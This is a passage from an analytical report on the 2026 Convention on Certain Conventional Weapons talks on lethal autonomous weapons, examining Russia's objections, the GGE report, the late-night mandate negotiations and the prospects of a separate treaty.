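These disputes have strengthened criticism of the consensus rule for procedural decisions. Even someone who accepts consensus for new weapons law may find it hard to see why one government should be able to block a meeting's agenda. Many other UN bodies settle such questions by majority vote. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, writes that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement". Any party can therefore withhold agreement on a small matter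 to gain leverage over a large one.

Ireland warned in March 2022 that such tactics would damage the convention's credibility, and they have since made it harder to find presidents for its meetings. The parties cut their November 2025 meeting from three days to one, and its Ugandan president had agreed to serve on the understanding that it would be shortened, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meets under shortened format* (2025). The parties also struggled to find a president for the review conference. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had the right to nominate one but did not, and the Western group proposed the Swiss ambassador, Julian Thöni, in June 2026.

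### Why Russia wants LAWS kept in the CCW

Treaty supporters have also taken the issue to the UN General Assembly, where states can vote. Russia voted against the resolutions on LAWS in 2023 and 2024. It explained its second vote in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), delivered on 6 November in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. Russia had also voted against ten individual paragraphs, including one that provided for informal consultations in New York.

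Russia called the CCW "the only optimal" platform. It argued that the GGE brings together all the key states working on the technology and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. It said talks in New York would add nothing and might undermine the GGE's search for consensus. It also complained that the resolution switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", which could complicate the GGE's work on a common description.

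The argument about participation is a good one, and many governments share it. Varella lists fourteen states that described the CCW in November 2024 as the appropriate or most appropriate forum, including China, France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022), by the campaign group Article 36, criticised Norway, the Netherlands and Germany for claiming that the CCW was the only appropriate forum, and called the claim "increasingly desperate". In 2024, Brazil valued the presence of the major powers but said that this was no excuse for "indefinite delays".

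Russia also cites the guiding principles of 2019 in support. But they call the CCW *an* appropriate framework, which leaves room for others.

Supporters of the resolution replied that the New York consultations would complement the GGE. Austria and New Zealand said the consultations would add momentum and include more states, and Ireland wanted to use them to discuss concerns beyond IHL. Russia answered that the GGE already covers every relevant issue. Yet in the same statement it objected to the emphasis on ethics and human rights, which were among the concerns Ireland and others wanted to discuss. It is hard to argue both that the New York consultations would duplicate the GGE and that they would focus on matters that deserve less attention.

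There is also little evidence of the harm that Russia predicted. The GGE adopted its report by consensus in September 2026, after the Assembly had passed both resolutions. The group might have agreed on more without a second track, but fear that the talks would move to New York could equally have encouraged compromise.

Russia's appeal to inclusiveness is even weaker. In New York it said that all interested parties, including relevant international organisations, were welcome in the GGE. One week later in Geneva, it refused to confirm the rules for the meeting of CCW parties unless observers were limited to speaking once each, at the end. It also listed the "engagement of new participants" among its complaints about the New York track.

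### Forums for military AI

In its 2026 paper on where states should discuss military AI in general, Russia favours the GGE, under a new mandate, and the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all UN members that makes recommendations. It rejects the Conference on Disarmament, which has been deadlocked for years, arguing that a new subject would make matters worse. It also rejects a new UN working group, citing the UN's shortage of money. It calls the REAIM summits, a series of international meetings on the responsible use of military AI, "destructive", arguing that a small circle of states would set standards there and impose them on everyone else. Russia would let outside organisations advise if they stayed "depoliticized" and within their competence.

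The point about money is fair, but Russia has not applied it evenly. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, took pride in Russia's role in starting a UN working group on information security. He welcomed the permanent body that will succeed it and said that Russia was ready to discuss legally binding agreements there. Russia therefore does not oppose new UN bodies as such, or new law in every field. He praised the new body for deciding by consensus, on procedure as well as policy, and for letting states regulate the involvement of outside groups. Russia defends or demands the same features in the CCW, and they predict its choice of forum better than cost or inclusiveness does.

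Russia does contribute to some talks that the Assembly has set up. It asked the UN to take its 2026 paper into account when summarising informal consultations on military AI. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that participants at UN talks on the subject in Geneva that year considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges, but reached no consensus.

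The Disarmament Commission has also had procedural disputes, but there the United States held up a discussion that Russia preferred. *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections* (Flatoff, 2026) reported that the commission suspended its opening meeting in April 2026 because the United States refused to have emerging technology on the agenda and said that the commission was the wrong forum for it.

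## The failed attempt to start treaty negotiations in 2026

On 4 September 2026, the GGE, Russia's preferred forum, adopted a report on its three years of work. The report, the group's main result, contains the "elements of an instrument" that the parties had requested in 2023. Ten weeks later, the review conference had to decide what to do with them.

### The September report

The GGE described LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the final version only requires them to be "operating together". The GGE's chair, In den Bosch, told delegates that the two phrases meant the same thing. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international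 lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this, and thinks a sensor might now count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed data to one.

The quoted wording also makes no exception for munitions, so Russia accepted a much broader description than its own 2024 description. It risked little, because the report is not binding and leaves later discussions open.

The rest of the report is closer to Russia's views. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, states should operate LAWS under responsible human command. They should suitably limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. Most of the limits on operations were already on Russia's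 2024 list of measures from which each state may choose.

Russia and the United States had weakened the text before they accepted it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), they and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported passages. The final version does not mention the design and development of lethal autonomous weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to international humanitarian law where earlier drafts covered all international law.

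Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but other evidence supports its account. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, published on the day of adoption, Le Poidevin (2026) cited two diplomatic sources who said that both countries had proposed late changes and deletions. UNODA lists a revised draft from 3 September, the day before adoption. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

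It is less clear which government wanted which cut. Russia had objected in writing to all four technical terms in 2025, and in June 2026 to bringing ethics into discussions of military AI, so it very probably wanted those deletions. Its papers are weaker evidence of who wanted to remove design and development.

Some of the substance survived, including part of what "predictability" meant. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told the preparatory meeting in September that people must still be able to understand how LAWS will be used and what effects to expect. But the Red Cross pointed out in a paper for the review conference that the GGE had only confirmed general principles of IHL and had not agreed on specific prohibitions. 日本時事新聞 reports that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text.

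### The rival mandates

The GGE recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria argued that another mandate to deliberate would solve nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions".

日本時事新聞 compared the proposals in the conference papers with the mandate that the parties eventually adopted:

| | Product | Deadline | Formal meetings |
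|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Committee chair | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument, legal status open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama sponsored the one-year plan. They wanted negotiators to deal with the remaining disagreements while drafting, instead of debating them all again first. Fifty states, including France and Germany, had called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. At the conference, about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline, according to Løvold. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, could give the mistaken impression that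 the 50 states proposed this deadline.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee dealing with LAWS, released his two-year plan on 23 October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The plan won a clear majority early in the conference.

The United Kingdom, Germany and France offered a third approach. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that they proposed starting negotiations on an instrument without first deciding whether it should be binding. This would have let governments that disagreed about the legal form begin drafting together, but it would have left the largest disagreement until the end, when a single state could still refuse a binding text.

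In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding text, saying that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. These are advantages, but a government can also abandon a voluntary text more easily than a treaty. Like Russia, the United States also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions and that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians.

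The United States had also been lobbying for its position. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin in September that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and two diplomats said that the United States had formally asked at least six countries to support it. One of the diplomats saw this as a sign that the United States wanted consensus, and it probably did, on its own terms. Russia was therefore not the only objector, and a change in its position would not have been enough to secure a treaty.

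### The last night

By Thursday 19 November, diplomats had put all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. Løvold describes what happened next:

- On Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" was on the table as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what this meant, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols.
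- During Friday night, supporters of a treaty went back to a plain "protocol". They then retreated to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and finally dropped the presumption.
- At around 2:00 on Saturday, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
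- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference ended shortly before 5:00. Løvold's account is the most detailed, but he was describing a closed meeting and works for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder, Beatrice Fihn, criticised the outcome. Schialer's draft and the final document confirm the original and final wording, but they do not show who demanded each change, and the final document does not name the states that prevented the adoption of an agenda. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian also reported that an all-night session had failed to overcome Russian objections, so Russia's part in the outcome is fairly well established.

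The American role in those last hours is less clear. Løvold blames both countries in his headline, but he names only Russia as objecting to the 2:00 text. The United States might have accepted that text, since the promise of a treaty had been removed, but it did not have to say whether it would while Russia was still refusing.

Løvold also reports a rumour that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. This may have been true, or it may have been a bargaining tactic, since a diplomat without instructions cannot make concessions. Moscow had known about Schialer's proposal for four weeks, so if its delegation still had no such instructions, that was most likely deliberate. It was also consistent with Russia's public statements in September.

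### What the parties agreed

Under the new mandate, the GGE must produce an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature", a phrase the parties had used in 2023. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The group will also examine whether IHL needs codifying or developing. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

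日本時事新聞, citing the adopted version of the final document, reports that the GGE will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. The chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting, to be held from 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group will submit its report to the 2028 meeting. The parties also endorsed the September elements and added one full-time post to the convention's small support staff.

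Russia and the United States got only part of what they had sought, although Løvold concludes that they got what they wanted. The United States had wanted an explicitly non-binding text and a deadline in 2031. Russia had wanted a forum for discussions, but the group must now write a text. Both countries can still stop the text from becoming law. The GGE has to adopt its recommendation on legal form by consensus, so Russia can refuse a protocol in 2028, as it refused the word "negotiate" in 2026.

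People who judged the outcome against the previous mandate tended to see progress. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might be half full or half empty, ABC News reported. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward", according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, a post by a Swiss law professor (Ziegler, 2026). The ministry had an interest in presenting the conference as a success because its ambassador presided over it.

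People who judged the outcome by what most governments had wanted were much less impressed. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, as it reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The coalition called the result a "watered-down mandate". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, but saw the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal. Max Tegmark, chair of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, described "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years" in the group's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

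The critics are right about the main issue, because the parties had spent three years avoiding the question of whether the rules should be binding and then postponed it for two more. "Empty" is still too harsh, because drafting an instrument is harder than listing its elements and will force governments to defend specific wording.

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol. If treaty supporters had followed this advice and blocked the final text themselves, the GGE would have had no mandate. That might have pushed more governments towards a separate treaty, but it would also have ended the only formal talks on LAWS that include Russia, China and the United States. Even the seven sponsors of the one-year plan let the weaker text pass.

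### Why does Russia object?

The most common explanation for Russia's opposition is that it wants to develop these weapons freely. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News attributes this motive to both Russia and the United States. The explanation fits the pattern of opposition, because the most prominent opponents, Russia, the United States and Israel, all have advanced weapons programmes. Russia is also fighting a war in which drones are very important.

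One problem with this explanation is that Russia could stay out of a protocol and keep its own weapons while its adversaries gave up theirs. In narrow military terms, it should be happy to let them do so.

The explanation is more plausible if Russia is worried about something other than a direct legal obligation. Even a treaty that Russia never joined could make the weapons disreputable, discourage foreign companies from supplying parts, or affect how courts and other governments interpret existing law. Several of the November drafts would have had the new text "clarify" or "codify" IHL, which already binds Russia. If most countries agreed that IHL requires strict limits on targets, Russia would find it harder to claim that it was complying without them, which gives it a reason to object early.

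A related explanation is that Russia is protecting its arms industry. The removal of "design and development" from the September report supports this, since those words could have placed duties on manufacturers. But the United States was also asking for changes, and we do not know which country wanted this one. Russia's stated concern about civilian robotics fits an industrial motive, but we would expect Russia to express that concern whatever its motive.

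In *Great Power Identity in Russia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Anna Nadibaidze argues that Russia's idea of itself as a great power guides its position. She studied Russia's written and spoken statements in the CCW from 2014 to 2022. The most important elements of this identity, in her view, are that Russia promotes a world with several centres of power and wants other states to recognise it as an equal participant in global affairs.

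A desire for equal status explains some behaviour that military advantage does not. A government that cares about equal status would value a forum where nobody can outvote it, and would resent standards written by a few Western states. It might also complain of discrimination against its delegation, as Russia did in 2022.

Identity is a weaker explanation for Russia's opposition to a treaty, because the United States reached nearly the same position without a comparable need for recognition. The evidence is also hard to interpret. Diplomats write official statements to persuade other governments, and talk of equality is persuasive in the UN whether or not it reflects the real motive. Nadibaidze's study ends before the events of 2026.

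Military interests probably explain why Russia does not want new rules, and status helps to explain why it is so attached to the CCW.

### A treaty outside the CCW

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute called on frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold also argued that they would have to. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are the model for doing so.

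The 2026 attempt closely resembles an earlier one on cluster munitions. In October 2006, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked a CCW review conference for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, as Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* shows. Four of these six were also among the seven sponsors in 2026. The six did not get a treaty within the CCW but obtained one outside it two years later.

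A separate treaty on LAWS could contain the rules that the GGE left out, such as a ban on weapons that target people. It also has enough supporters for negotiations to begin. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for the CCW to move to negotiations. Only five voted against, including Russia and the United States. However, the 163 states asked for talks within the CCW, on "an instrument" that need not be binding. Some of them would probably not follow Austria or Mexico into a process without the major powers.

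The main objection is that such a treaty would not bind the armies that matter most. 日本時事新聞 makes this point from Japan's perspective. Russia, North Korea and the United States voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. If all four stayed out, Japan would accept limits that its neighbours and its main ally did not. The recent withdrawals from the mine ban suggest that states bordering Russia have the same worry.

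Supporters can fairly reply that a CCW protocol would have the same gap, because Russia could decline to join that too. Staying in the CCW lets Russia influence the text without committing to accept the result. The stronger argument for staying is that the United States or China might eventually join a protocol they had helped to write, even if Russia did not.

LAWS would also be harder to ban than mines were. A government can count and destroy its landmines. Sari points out that autonomy may depend on software and on a network of sensors that changes from one attack to the next. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether a treaty member was complying. A treaty could still set rules on targets, areas and duration, which armies can write into their orders. But its members would have to rely heavily on each other's promises, and they would face opponents who had not joined.

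Supporters of negotiations have one option left within the CCW, the Article 8 route. By September, 70 CCW parties had backed negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, which is in principle enough to use it. The new mandate makes both Article 8 and a move to another forum harder to pursue before 2028, because any government that prefers to wait can now cite the drafting in Geneva as a reason. Løvold reported that Belgium had warned in October that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, but governments that lose confidence in it would not necessarily fund another forum.
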